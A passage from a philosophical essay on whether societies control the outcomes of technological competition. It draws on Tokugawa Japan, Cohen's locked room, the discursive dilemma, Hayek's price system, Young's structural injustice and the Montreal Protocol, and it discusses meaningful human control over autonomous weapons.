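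Wiblin raised a similar doubt with Dafoe, using modern Britain as his example. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, he said, and surely does not choose its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot and that countries now share much more of a common culture. He added that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still move a government to reform. That is true, but the warning may also come from a minister who wants a bigger budget, and the fact that it wins votes does not show that the danger is real.

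### Whether the theory could turn out false

A theory of this kind can easily become circular. If "fit" means "whatever survived", no evidence could count against the claim that the fittest systems survive. To avoid this, researchers have to measure a system's advantage separately from its survival, for example by the cost of a ton of steel or the range of a rifle, and use it to predict which societies will change and how soon.

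Dafoe's treatment of Japan shows the difficulty with "how soon". He says that Japan's choice was limited by how long Western countries chose to leave it alone. The theory therefore fits both a Japan that holds out for 200 years and a Japan that gives in. It can be tested only if someone says in advance how long a society in a given position can hold out. It would count against the theory if exposed societies held out as long as sheltered ones, or if countries facing no serious rival modernized their armies as fast as countries facing several.

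Vicarious selection needs a separate test. If people value growth and military strength because of competition, those values should weaken some time after the competition does, whereas they should last if they are simply part of a culture. Researchers could compare countries whose enemies disappeared with similar countries whose enemies remained, but they would have to allow a generation or more for habits to fade.

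Japan is also a single case, and Dafoe picked it because it was clear. He says that most cases are less clean. Japan shows that competition can overturn a whole social order, but not how often this happens.

### Switching competition off

The Tokugawa period also shows that a state can suspend selection inside its borders. Before unification, villages and lords had to defend themselves, so weapons were worth having. According to Enomoto, Hideyoshi settled boundary disputes between domains and sent quarrels between villages to court. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used bows, spears or guns in a fight over land or water. Some villages owned hundreds of weapons but held back from using them for fear of punishment. As the domains took over security, villagers had less need to carry weapons.

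This fits Dafoe's theory, but it also limits how far the theory can support a claim that nobody could have prevented an outcome. Competition between villages was once as real as competition between states, and a government ended most of it, though brutally. Laws on working hours similarly limit competition between firms, so an employer who wants to treat staff decently no longer loses business to one who doesn't.

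States have no government above them, but they can make treaties. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships, in a 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan. For over a decade none of them had to outbuild the others in battleships, although they competed in cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty weakened selection as long as the strongest competitors preferred it to an arms race.

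### Whether competing is a choice

People who say that competition leaves them no choice may be mistaken or making an excuse. Dotson (2015) cites Dafoe's article among studies of how people come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. Such a belief can have the same effect as a real constraint, since a firm that expects ruin if it refuses a new machine will buy the machine whether or not ruin was likely. One way to check whether the constraint was real is to find firms that refused and see what happened to them.

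Dafoe worries about the opposite mistake, that reformers who think every constraint is imaginary will spend their energy on changes that the system resists. Both mistakes are possible, and in Giddens's sense of agency, even a real constraint leaves a choice. The shogunate, for example, could have fought Perry, though it would probably have lost.

The pressure on Japan was the result of other people's choices. The United States was in no danger from Japan in 1853. It wanted trade, coal for its steamers and better treatment for shipwrecked whalers, and President Millard Fillmore could have kept Perry's ships at home without giving up much. But a Russian squadron reached Nagasaki about six weeks after Perry's first visit, also seeking a treaty. If Fillmore had held back, Japan would probably have gained only a little time. Japan would have been left alone for another generation only if the Americans,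 Russians, British and French had all stayed away.

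## What it means to control a collective outcome

Each of the four powers that might have opened Japan in the 1850s commanded its own navy, and together they could have left the country alone for longer. But no common body could decide for them, and each could expect that if it held back, another would open Japan. Whether they controlled the outcome depends on what we mean by control.

People who argue about technology use at least five standards, often without noticing when they switch between them:

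- Intention: someone aimed at the outcome and brought it about.
- Individual control: each actor controlled its own action.
- Joint ability: the outcome would have changed if enough people had acted differently together.
- Tracking: the outcome tends to change when the relevant people's reasons or preferences change.
- Collective control: the group has joint ability and also a working way to decide together, carry out the decision and correct it.

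### Two examples

The ten firms in the earlier example automated their safety checks to save money, and all ended up worse off than if none had. Nobody intended the higher insurance premiums that resulted. Each firm controlled its own check, and the ten had joint ability, since all would have been better off if seven had kept the manual check. They lacked collective control because no association or regulator could make and enforce a rule for them.

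The outcome can stay the same even when the firms come to think it much worse. A firm saves 3 by automating, and each firm that automates costs every firm 0.5. If accidents become more expensive and the 0.5 rises to 2.9, each firm is left with 3 − 29 = −26 instead of −2 when all ten automate. Every manager would then much prefer that all ten go back to manual checks, but each still gains 0.1 by automating, so all ten stay automated. With a saving of 3, the outcome is the same, and all the firms would prefer manual checks, whenever *c*, the cost that each automated firm imposes on every firm, is between 0.3 and 3.

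Nobody intends the price of eggs in a market with many farmers and shoppers, though each shopper decides whether to buy. Shoppers have the joint ability to lower the price, since it would fall if enough of them refused to pay it. Israeli shoppers did this with cottage cheese in 2011, after a Facebook campaign gave them a way to act together. Without such a campaign, shoppers have no collective control over the price.

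But the price does track what people want. If more people take up baking, eggs get more expensive and farmers keep more hens. It tracks some people's wants more than others', because it depends on how much money they spend. If a household that spends £200 a week on food moves a tenth of that to eggs, it adds £20 to demand. A household that spends £50 and moves the same share adds only £5, though it may like eggs just as much. The price also responds to what people buy, not to what they think the price should be. Patients who consider insulin far too expensive still buy it.

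The table adds a case in which the ten firms have formed an association that bans automated checks, fines any firm that uses them, and can repeal the ban.

| Standard | Ten firms automate | Market price of eggs | Ten firms with an enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | No | No | Yes |
| Individual control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking | Not while *c* is between 0.3 and 3 | Yes, in proportion to spending | Yes |
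| Collective control | No | No | Yes |

Two people may agree about every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the ten firms controlled what happened to them. Someone who has individual control or joint ability in mind will say that the firms did, while someone who has intention or collective control in mind will say that they did not.

### The locked room

People often defend an arrangement by pointing out that anyone who dislikes it can leave, but this overlooks whether everyone could leave. *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (G. A. Cohen, 1983) illustrates the problem with ten people in a room that has one locked door and one key. Any of them could pick up the key, open the door and go, but the door lets only one person through and then locks for good. Nobody tries to leave, and if one person did, the others would not interfere.

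Each of the ten is therefore free to leave, but only as long as the other nine stay where they are. Whatever anyone does, at least nine people will remain in the room. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. If we write ◇ for "it is possible that" and L₁ for "person 1 leaves", then

◇L₁, ◇L₂, … , ◇L₁₀ are all true, but ◇(L₁ and L₂) is false

Cohen's real subject was the working class. Some defenders of capitalism argued that nothing forces workers to sell their labour, since any of them can save up and open a shop. Cohen granted that many individual workers could, and pointed to immigrants in Britain who had. But there was room for only so many small businesses, so most workers would remain workers however hard they all tried.

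Not every case of collective unfreedom is an injustice. The hundred members of a tennis club with one court may each be free to book it for noon on Sunday, but they can't all have it. Such cases may be common and usually harmless, but the members as a group are still unfree to do what each is free to do alone. This kind of unfreedom can also be described in terms of individuals, because no person in the room is free to leave together with somebody else. That answers the objection that only individuals can be free or unfree, and that none of the ten lacks any freedom.

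The ten firms are in the opposite position. None of them can escape the higher premiums alone, but all ten can do it together. So we can't infer what people can do together from what each of them can or can't do alone. A commuter may be able to give up her car by moving next to the railway station, but the town's commuters can't all do the same, because there are only a few hundred houses near the station.

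The room also shows that joint ability depends on whom we include. The ten prisoners can't all get out on their own, but they can if we include the jailer and he changes the door.

### Whether a crowd can act

Four strangers on a beach see a swimmer drifting out to sea. A rescue boat lies nearby, and it takes four people to lift it. If all four go to the boat, they have a 95 per cent chance of saving the swimmer. But none of them knows what the others will do, and each has only a 60 per cent chance of going. If they decide independently, the chance of a rescue is

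0.6⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.12

Philosophers disagree about whether the four strangers "can" save the swimmer. Many hold that an action is feasible if the agent would probably succeed if they tried. It is clear enough what trying involves for one person, but for four strangers the chance of success is 95 per cent if we assume that all of them try, and 12 per cent if we don't. If one of them shouts "You three, help me lift this", and each of the others becomes 95 per cent likely to come, the chance of a rescue rises to about 81 per cent (0.95³ × 0.95) without anyone becoming stronger.

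The dispute matters because most people think nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) asked how we can determine what a collective can do and what its obligations would require of its members. In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) defended two alternatives to saying that an uncoordinated group has an obligation. We could bring up better people, who would coordinate willingly when needed, or build better groups, with a framework already in place for bringing members into action. The shout on the beach is a very small example of such a framework.

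The philosopher Sean Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, takes the more permissive view that even fairly unstructured groups can have obligations. He probably includes the prewar powers, and perhaps even the people of the world at large.

We can accept part of each view. The four strangers are jointly able to lift the boat. This is a fact about them and the boat, and it is why shouting is worthwhile. But an obligation has to guide somebody, and "The four of you ought to launch the boat" guides nobody until at least one of them takes it as a reason to do something in particular, such as shouting. So a crowd may be able to do something without being obliged to do it, although its members may well be obliged to organize the crowd.

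The political philosopher Philip Pettit uses the word "can" more strictly. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), he considers whether the world ought to be divided into states. Any state could in principle give up its power, but none dares to, for fear that others would take over its people and territory. Pettit concludes that there is no practical point in arguing that the system should be abolished, because "there is no agent to which we can address a suitable prescription".

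Pettit's description of the trap is convincing, but the lack of an agent may be temporary. The leading naval powers had no common authority over battleships before they met in Washington, yet they agreed on limits there. His stronger argument is that all states are vanishingly unlikely to agree to dissolve themselves, which is a judgement about the odds. Joint ability alone leaves out those odds, so humanity counts as able to stop fighting wars tomorrow, however unlikely that is.

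### Tracking and tracing

Joint ability concerns what would happen if people acted differently, while tracking concerns what would happen if they had different reasons. Philosophers have developed the idea of tracking most carefully for machines.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, have demanded that these weapons stay under "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, since an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is involved but doesn't really control anything. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

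A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base this condition on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people have the kind of control over an action that responsibility requires only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but be unable to act on that reason. The ten firms are in a similar state when premiums rise and they all carry on as before.

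The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but it did so by detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough to establish tracking, which also depends on what would have happened in cases that have not come up.

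The same caution applies to societies. Suppose a country's cities grow outwards for forty years while most of its people want houses with gardens. The growth appears to track what people want, but to be sure, we would need to know whether the cities would have stopped growing outwards if people had come to prefer flats, or whether developers and road-builders would have carried on regardless.

Tracing requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. Philosophers developed the idea for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be in no state to make a decision when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink.

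At least one person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody is malicious, and each relevant fact is known to someone in the chain. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as outside meaningful human control, because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use.

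They also stress that control can serve bad ends. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the commander has control of the weapon and is to blame for what it does.

Applying these conditions to a whole society changes them in several ways. With a weapon or a car, engineers can list the people whose reasons should count, including users, designers and legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that list open and admit that drawing it up is a moral decision. In a society, the people on the list want incompatible things. A city's house prices may track the wishes of owners, who want them to rise, and go against those of tenants.

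Tracing is harder to satisfy for a whole society, and less attractive. Nobody designed the housing market, and no official understands all of it. If one person understood a whole society, directed it and accepted the blame, tracing would be satisfied, but most people would call that a dictatorship. It seems better to require that identifiable people answer for each important part, and that someone has the job of watching how the parts interact.

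Testing is also harder, because nobody can rerun a country's last forty years with different public opinion the way engineers can show a program another thousand photographs. Researchers can compare countries, or look at what happened when opinion changed, but other things will differ too.

Finally, an outcome may shape people's reasons instead of responding to them. If a town loses its buses and its inhabitants come to love driving, the outcome matches their preferences, but only because their preferences adapted to it. Winner called this kind of adjustment "reverse adaptation". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude something similar for individuals when they compare a system that fails the tracing condition to a person acting under brainwashing or subliminal persuasion, who responds to someone's reasons but not to his own. This line is hard to draw for a whole population, since everyone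 gets some preferences from where they grew up. A reasonable test would be whether people would still want the outcome if they knew how they had come to want it.

### Influence with a direction

Suppose a wise committee governs a country, always listens carefully and never adopts a policy that people could not accept. Its decisions track the citizens' reasons very well, but Pettit argues that the citizens still do not control it, because nothing forces the committee to behave this way. If it lost interest in their views tomorrow, they could do nothing about it.

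For Pettit, control is influence that gives a process a direction. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) reports his example of a crossroads. If you stand in the middle waving your arms, you influence the traffic but don't control it, because you only cause chaos. A police officer who does the same produces a pattern, and so controls the traffic. People governed by a wise committee lack control for a different reason: they get a direction they like, but they don't impose it.

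Unlike an officer's control of traffic at a crossroads, popular control requires the people themselves to supply the influence. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013), a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, requires each citizen's influence to be individual, effective and unconditioned (roughly, not dependent on anyone's goodwill). That influence must also push the state in a direction acceptable to the citizens who are willing to live on equal terms with others. The book contrasts influence that supports a popular direction with influence that is merely wayward.

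Citizens can have control without making every decision themselves. Pettit compares them to someone who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad and gives a friend her passport, telling him to return it only with a week's notice. If she asks for it on a Friday evening and he refuses, he is interfering with her, but on her own terms. Pettit also offers a test of whether citizens have enough control. If they do, someone who loses from a decision, such as a homeowner whose street is rezoned, can see it as bad luck and has no reason to blame a hostile will.

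Pettit admits that people will never agree on particular policies. He suggests that when they argue in terms everyone regards as relevant, such as fairness or efficiency, they gradually establish shared norms, and that good institutions can then stop a government from breaking those norms.

Ingham objects that this provides less than Pettit promised. A policy may comply with every norm that all citizens share and still be unacceptable to all of them, because each also holds norms that the others reject. Worse, the government may respond perversely to a change of mind. Ingham's example has two citizens and three policies, *x*, *y* and *z*. The government likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*, and it may choose any policy that complies with the norms both citizens accept.

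At first both citizens believe in fair equality of opportunity, which rules out *z*, so the government chooses *x*. The second citizen dislikes this, because she also believes in a strict meritocracy, which only *y* would satisfy. She then gives up both principles and adopts one that permits only *x*, the policy already in force. Her change of mind leads the government to replace *x* with *z*, which neither citizen accepts, because they no longer share a norm that rules *z* out.

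Ingham then proves that popular control, as Pettit models it, will sometimes work in this perverse way unless one citizen's norms alone fix the policy, as a dictator's would. This result damages Pettit's model more than his general requirement. It illustrates the requirement well, because the second citizen has influence but it pushes the government away from what she wants.

### Three voters

Even if everybody has an equal vote and the state does exactly what the votes require, the votes may require contradictory things. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. In one example, three people who own the company they work for must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, perhaps a guard against electric shocks. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the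 loss of pay is bearable, but not otherwise.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, since each finds one condition unmet and therefore votes against the sacrifice. But for each of the three conditions, a majority thinks it is met, so the group unanimously rejects a sacrifice that its majority views support. If the workers vote on the conditions and draw the conclusion, they give up the pay rise, which none of them wants to do. If they vote directly on the pay rise, they keep it, but they can't justify that decision by the group's views on the conditions.

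The clash can arise with only two conditions, such as when a court must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. If each of three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views, 6 of the 64 possible sets of votes produce a clash, or about 9 per cent. Real judges do not vote at random, so this is only a rough indication that the problem is not extremely rare.

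Inconsistency can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority opposes those cuts, the party has three policies that each have majority support but are inconsistent with one another.

List and Pettit proved that better voting rules cannot remove the problem altogether. If a procedure accepts any combination of consistent individual views, counts everyone equally and settles every question by the same rule, it cannot guarantee that the group will have a view on every question and that those views will be consistent. The result resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about ranking options, but it concerns judgements about connected questions.

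Groups cope by giving up one of these requirements. A court can vote only on the separate issues and derive the verdict from those votes. A committee can let its chair settle a contradiction, or leave a question unanswered. The choice of method can decide the result, so in the workers' case whoever chooses the method also decides on the pay rise. Groups can still control some things, but "the will of the people" may not exist until a procedure has produced it, and a majority that dislikes the result needs some way to reopen the question. The ten firms do not have this problem, because they all want the same thing.

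### Choosing a standard

Individual control is too weak a standard. The prisoners in Cohen's room and the managers of the ten firms have it, but it does not help them get the result they want. Joint ability is also too weak on its own, because groups have it over almost everything people do, including wars. Joint ability is still worth establishing, since it would be pointless to set up a regulator for something people could not change even by acting together.

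Intending an outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. If a central bank keeps inflation close to 2 per cent but gets 2.3 per cent one year, nobody intended that figure, yet it would be odd to say that the bank had lost control of inflation. An arsonist intends the fire he starts but may have no control over it ten minutes later.

Tracking people's preferences comes much closer to control. If an outcome never responds to what people want, they don't control it, whatever institutions they have. But an outcome may track their preferences because a market happens to work well or a committee happens to be kind, and then people have no recourse when the tracking stops.

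A definition of collective control is too strict if it requires unanimity, perfect foresight or a single coherent public will, because by that standard no democracy has ever controlled its own tax rates. It is more useful to treat control as a matter of degree, which depends on who is entitled to decide, whether others will carry out the decision, and how long it takes to discover and correct a mistake. A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a parliament may be entitled to pass laws but have nobody to enforce them.

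Given these distinctions, constructivists can fairly claim that individual choices shape technology and that people can often change where it leads by acting together. Ellul's followers are wrong if they think technique leaves people nothing to decide. But Heisenberg's claim that the spread of technology had gone beyond human control holds if he meant collective control, because in his time no institution could have decided for all nations, and each nation had reason to keep up with the others. His claim leaves open whether nations could ever create such an institution, or whether agreements on particular weapons or industries could be enough without one.

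The organizers of cycle races had more control than Heisenberg's nations. If they had agreed on a ban on air tyres that they could enforce, and could lift the next season, they would have had collective control over their own races. That control would not have covered what people rode to work, and it would have lasted only until a rival organizer allowed the faster bicycles.

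## When an outcome nobody chose counts as lost control

People can lose control of something only if they once had it. If race organizers had banned air tyres and a rival had then allowed them, the organizers would have lost control of what serious racers rode, and it would be easy to say when. People who say that humanity has lost control of technology also imply that it once had control, but they rarely say when.

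A riverside town without a dam has never controlled its spring floods, so it cannot lose control of them. If it builds a dam and neglects the gates until they rust shut, it has lost control of the water. A town with working gates may still elect a council that keeps the reservoir so low that every garden dies in August. That is a bad result, but the town has not lost control, because voters can replace the council. In some years the dead gardens may do more harm than a flood would have, so the size of the harm does not show whether anyone has lost control.

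### Who had control, and over what

A claim that control has been lost needs a baseline that specifies who had control, over what, when and by which standard. TU Wien's *Are We Losing Control?*, an essay about AI, starts with who had control and asks whether "we" means all 7.8 billion human beings. If it does, the claim is hard to assess, because all those people have never decided anything together.

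The other parts of the baseline matter just as much. Suppose fifty villages along a river each run their own mill by a vote of the villagers, and then merge into one county. Each village's share of the vote on its own mill falls from all of it to a fiftieth. But the county can stop the upstream villages from fouling the river, which no village could do alone. Saying only that the villagers "lost control" describes what happened to the mills, but omits the small share they gained in controlling the river, which nobody controlled before.

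Whether control has been lost also depends on which of the five standards of control we use. If the county council stops meeting, the villagers still have the joint ability to clean up the river, but they have lost collective control of the river until they find another way to decide.

### Whether there was ever anything to lose

One objection is that people have never directed history, so a new technology can hardly take that power away from them. Ferguson thought that nations stumble on their institutions, and Giddens wrote that history is not an intended project. Even the move from foraging to farming, the largest change in how people live, may have been nobody's decision. Roots of Progress' *The surrender of the gods, part 1* suggests that circumstances such as rising population density led or forced hunter-gatherers into it.

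The objection also appears in arguments about AI. *Human agency at stake*, a post on the LessWrong forum, discusses a manifesto in which the AI start-up Mechanize claims that people discover the "tech tree" rather than forge it, and do not control the path their technology takes. The post also reports a critic's reply that history is full of contingencies and that technology's outcomes diverge. The critic may well be right, but an outcome could have been different and still be outside anyone's control.

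A better reply is that people can lose part of an influence that was never complete. Suppose we could measure how far an outcome responds when people change their minds:

change in the outcome = *a* × change in what people want

If voters come to want taxes to be £100 a head higher and taxes rise by £40, then *a* is 0.4. If the same change in what voters want raises taxes by only £10 a generation later, *a* has fallen to 0.1. Voters have lost three-quarters of their influence, even though they never had full control.

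This reply is sound, but it applies only under two conditions. First, the influence must have had a direction, as Pettit requires of control. If a thousand people each pushed an outcome a different way, they lose very little when their influence disappears. Second, there must be some evidence for *a* at both times. Taxes may have stopped changing because the government ignores the voters, or because the voters already have the taxes they want.

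A claim of lost control must also compare control over the same outcome before and after. Roots of Progress describes farming as a major advance in human agency, because people ate crops they had sown and chose where to live. It also grants that the first farmers had few options and probably worked harder than foragers. They gained control over where their food grew, but may have had little control over whether to farm.

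The objection therefore refutes the claim that humanity once directed history and no longer does. Narrower claims could still be true, such as that the citizens of some country had more influence over its taxes in 1970 than they have now, but each needs its own evidence.

### Hayek's case for doing without control

An outcome that nobody controls may still be good. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) imagined that tin had become scarce, either because somebody had found a new use for it or because a source of supply had gone. The people who use tin don't need to know which. Its price rises, so they use less of it and buy more of its substitutes, whose prices then change too.

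Suppose the supply of tin falls by two tons. A cannery can replace two tons of its tin at an extra cost of £200 a ton, while a solder maker would have to spend an extra £2,000 a ton. An official who orders each firm to save one ton imposes costs of £2,200. If the price of tin rises by £500 a ton instead, the cannery saves both tons at a cost of £400 and the solder maker uses as much tin as before. The official could have ordered the same thing only if he had known both firms' costs, which each firm has a reason to exaggerate.

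Hayek thought that most useful economic knowledge is of this scattered kind. One person knows of a half-empty steamer and another of an idle machine, and no central board could gather all this in time to use it. He deliberately called the price system a "marvel", and thought that if somebody had designed it, people would have acclaimed it as one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind. He said language raises the same problem of "how to dispense with the need of conscious control".

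If he is right, it is a mistake to treat a lack of collective control as a harm in itself. A world committee that set the price of tin would give people more control over it, but would probably serve them worse than the market does. But the argument is strongest when prices include most of the costs. In 1970 the price of a can of hairspray included the metal, the propellant and the shop's rent, but not the damage the propellant would do to the ozone layer, so shoppers had no financial reason to limit that damage.

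In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek argued that people have some control over an unplanned order, which he compared to a crystal. Nobody can build a crystal by placing the atoms one at a time, but a chemist can create the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves. Similarly, people can change some of the rules that everyone follows, and so influence a society's general character but not its details. He concluded that relying on such an order both extends and limits our control, because we can bring about something far more complex than we could arrange ourselves, but we cannot decide who ends up where.

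Hayek also admitted that unplanned orders can go wrong. English common law grew case by case, as judges followed earlier decisions. He wrote that this growth may reach an "impasse" that judges cannot fix, because suddenly abandoning a bad rule is unfair to the people who relied on it. One of his examples is the law of landlord and tenant, which he thought had mostly followed the views of landlords because nearly all judges had long been landlords themselves. In such cases he wanted a legislature to change the law deliberately.

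### What makes an unplanned order harmful

That admission raises the question of how to recognize a bad rule. In a debate introduced by Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued that Hayek gives no answer. In Sandefur's example, an architect takes a Hayekian's advice and waits a year to see where students walk before laying paths on a new campus. After the year, the Hayekian tells him to wait another, because the students have changed. Sandefur argued that any plan, even a government's, can count as an experiment within a larger unplanned order, so Hayek's idea gives us no way to decide which plans to reject.

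The legal scholar John Hasnas replied that a constructed order, unlike a spontaneous one, has a designated final decision maker. This is a useful way to tell them apart, but not to judge which spontaneous orders are good. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* finds a more careful view in the Austrian economist Carl Menger, who held that an institution is not good merely because it was unplanned, or bad merely because it was planned.

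We should judge an unplanned order by more than its results, because results can change, and people who depend on a good result need some protection if it turns bad. They have some protection if the order responds to what they want, or if they can leave it. But as in Cohen's locked room, any one person may be able to leave even when not everyone can. A tin user can usually switch to aluminium, but a tenant who dislikes her city's rents can escape them only if other cities have jobs and cheaper flats.

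The remaining protection is people's ability to notice a serious harm and change the rules that cause it. English has no authority that could do this, but its speakers hardly need one. When "thou" dropped out of ordinary speech, they lost the distinction between addressing one person and addressing several. Many have since restored it with "y'all", "youse" or "you guys", without waiting for everyone else to agree. The ten firms with automated safety checks cannot repair their damage individually.

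An unplanned order is benign if it mostly serves the people who live under it and they can fix what goes badly wrong, alone or together. It is harmful if it does people serious damage that they cannot escape alone and have no working way to correct together.

### Sandy

The best-known example of harm without an obvious culprit comes from the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down block in the city to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere nearer work, but the few flats near the mall are very expensive. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but the waiting time for a housing subsidy is about two years.

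After two months Sandy settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from her job, and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as most landlords there do. She cannot pay it, so she faces homelessness.

Young argues that Sandy suffers an injustice and not just bad luck. A shortage of decent, affordable housing is predictable in a city like hers, and people cause it, mostly by doing normal and lawful things. Young professionals want to live near the centre, so investors finance conversions. Families move to suburbs with a good reputation, which brings better schools and shops there and drains money from city neighbourhoods, so the suburbs come to deserve their reputation. Earlier planners put the roads and railways where they are. Young calls the result a structural injustice, a harm that comes from processes many people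 take part in, and usually no one can trace which action caused which part of it.

The housing shortage in Sandy's city is equally unjust whether or not anyone lost control of it. Sandy has lost control over where she lives, but the people of her city have lost control of the shortage only if they once had some working way to keep housing affordable.

Young thought our usual idea of responsibility, which she called the liability model, fits such cases badly. Under that model we look back for the person whose action caused the harm, and finding that person usually clears everyone else. She would keep the model for people who deserve blame, such as landlords who discriminate against tenants. But she added a forward-looking kind of responsibility, which she called political responsibility. Everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to join with others in changing it, even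 if they have done nothing blameworthy. This includes Sandy, who may understand the problem better than the officials do. People have a good deal of discretion in how they carry out this responsibility.

Young recognized that this seems to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replied that people can set priorities by considering their connection to an injustice, their power over it, the privilege they get from it and their interest in changing it. A member of the zoning board has power, while Sandy has the strongest interest in change. A well-paid couple who buy one of the new condominiums have little power but are privileged, and could adapt to a change in the rules without serious hardship.

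Unlike a theory of blame, Young's account gives people a reason to organize before they have any collective control. But it leaves them discretion over how to act, which makes it difficult to say when somebody has failed. If the couple go to one public meeting about housing and then stay at home, Young gives no clear way to decide whether they have done enough. She also saw that the people with the most power to change a structure often have the most to gain from keeping it. She proposes that the less powerful put pressure on them, which may not work.

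### Whether a structure can dominate

Political philosophers disagree about whether something other than a person or an organization can dominate people like Sandy. Pettit has long held that it cannot, because being dominated means living at the mercy of somebody else's will, and a housing shortage has no will. Sandy's old landlord did have this kind of power, because he could sell her home without asking her. Others apply the term more broadly. In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that the market dominates employers as well as workers, since all of them have to adapt to the unpredictable results of what everybody else buys and sells.

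Suppose 1,000 families in a city need cheap flats and there are only 900. If every landlord became kind, stopped asking for deposits and never evicted anyone on a whim, no family would live at a landlord's mercy, but 100 families would still have nowhere to live. This is the best argument for extending the term, because those families would be helpless however well each landlord behaved. Pettit can answer that they suffer something serious, but not domination, and that if the law keeps the city short of flats, the state is an agent we can hold to account. Philosophy News' *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* notes that the landlords and agents Sandy dealt with all acted lawfully, and a legislature can change the law.

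Young's account makes it hard to treat a structure as a master, because she agrees with Giddens that structures exist only in what people do. "The structure dominates Sandy" is then only shorthand for what many people do under certain rules. Whether to call this domination matters less than how the remedies differ. Rights against landlords would protect tenants from a landlord's whims but would not add a hundred flats. People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. If a city once built enough cheap flats and then let the programme lapse, its residents may have lost control of the shortage even though no landlord, bank or official gained it.

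### The ozone layer

The best-known case of people bringing a harmful and unintended outcome under control began with refrigerators. Early models used poisonous gases, and around 1930 chemists replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later put CFCs into aerosol sprays, foams and air conditioners as well. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone in two steps:

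Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end and can repeat the reaction many thousands of times. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Nobody intended the damage, and until 1974 nobody foresaw it or was in a position to control it. After the warning, people knew about the risk but still had no way to act together. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but other countries went on using them. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries.

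The treaty also dealt with the problem the ten firms could not solve, which was that each firm did best by staying outside an agreement the others kept. The Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so countries lost trade by staying out, and the fund made joining cheaper. It helped that only a modest number of companies made CFCs and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the Protocol is one of the rare treaties that every country has ratified.

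The ozone layer itself is recovering much more slowly. CFC-12, once common in refrigerators, lasts about 100 years on average in the atmosphere. If all emissions of it stopped today, the share left after 50 years would be

e^(−50/100) ≈ 61 per cent

The most recent complete scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next is due for release at the end of 2026, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page of NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

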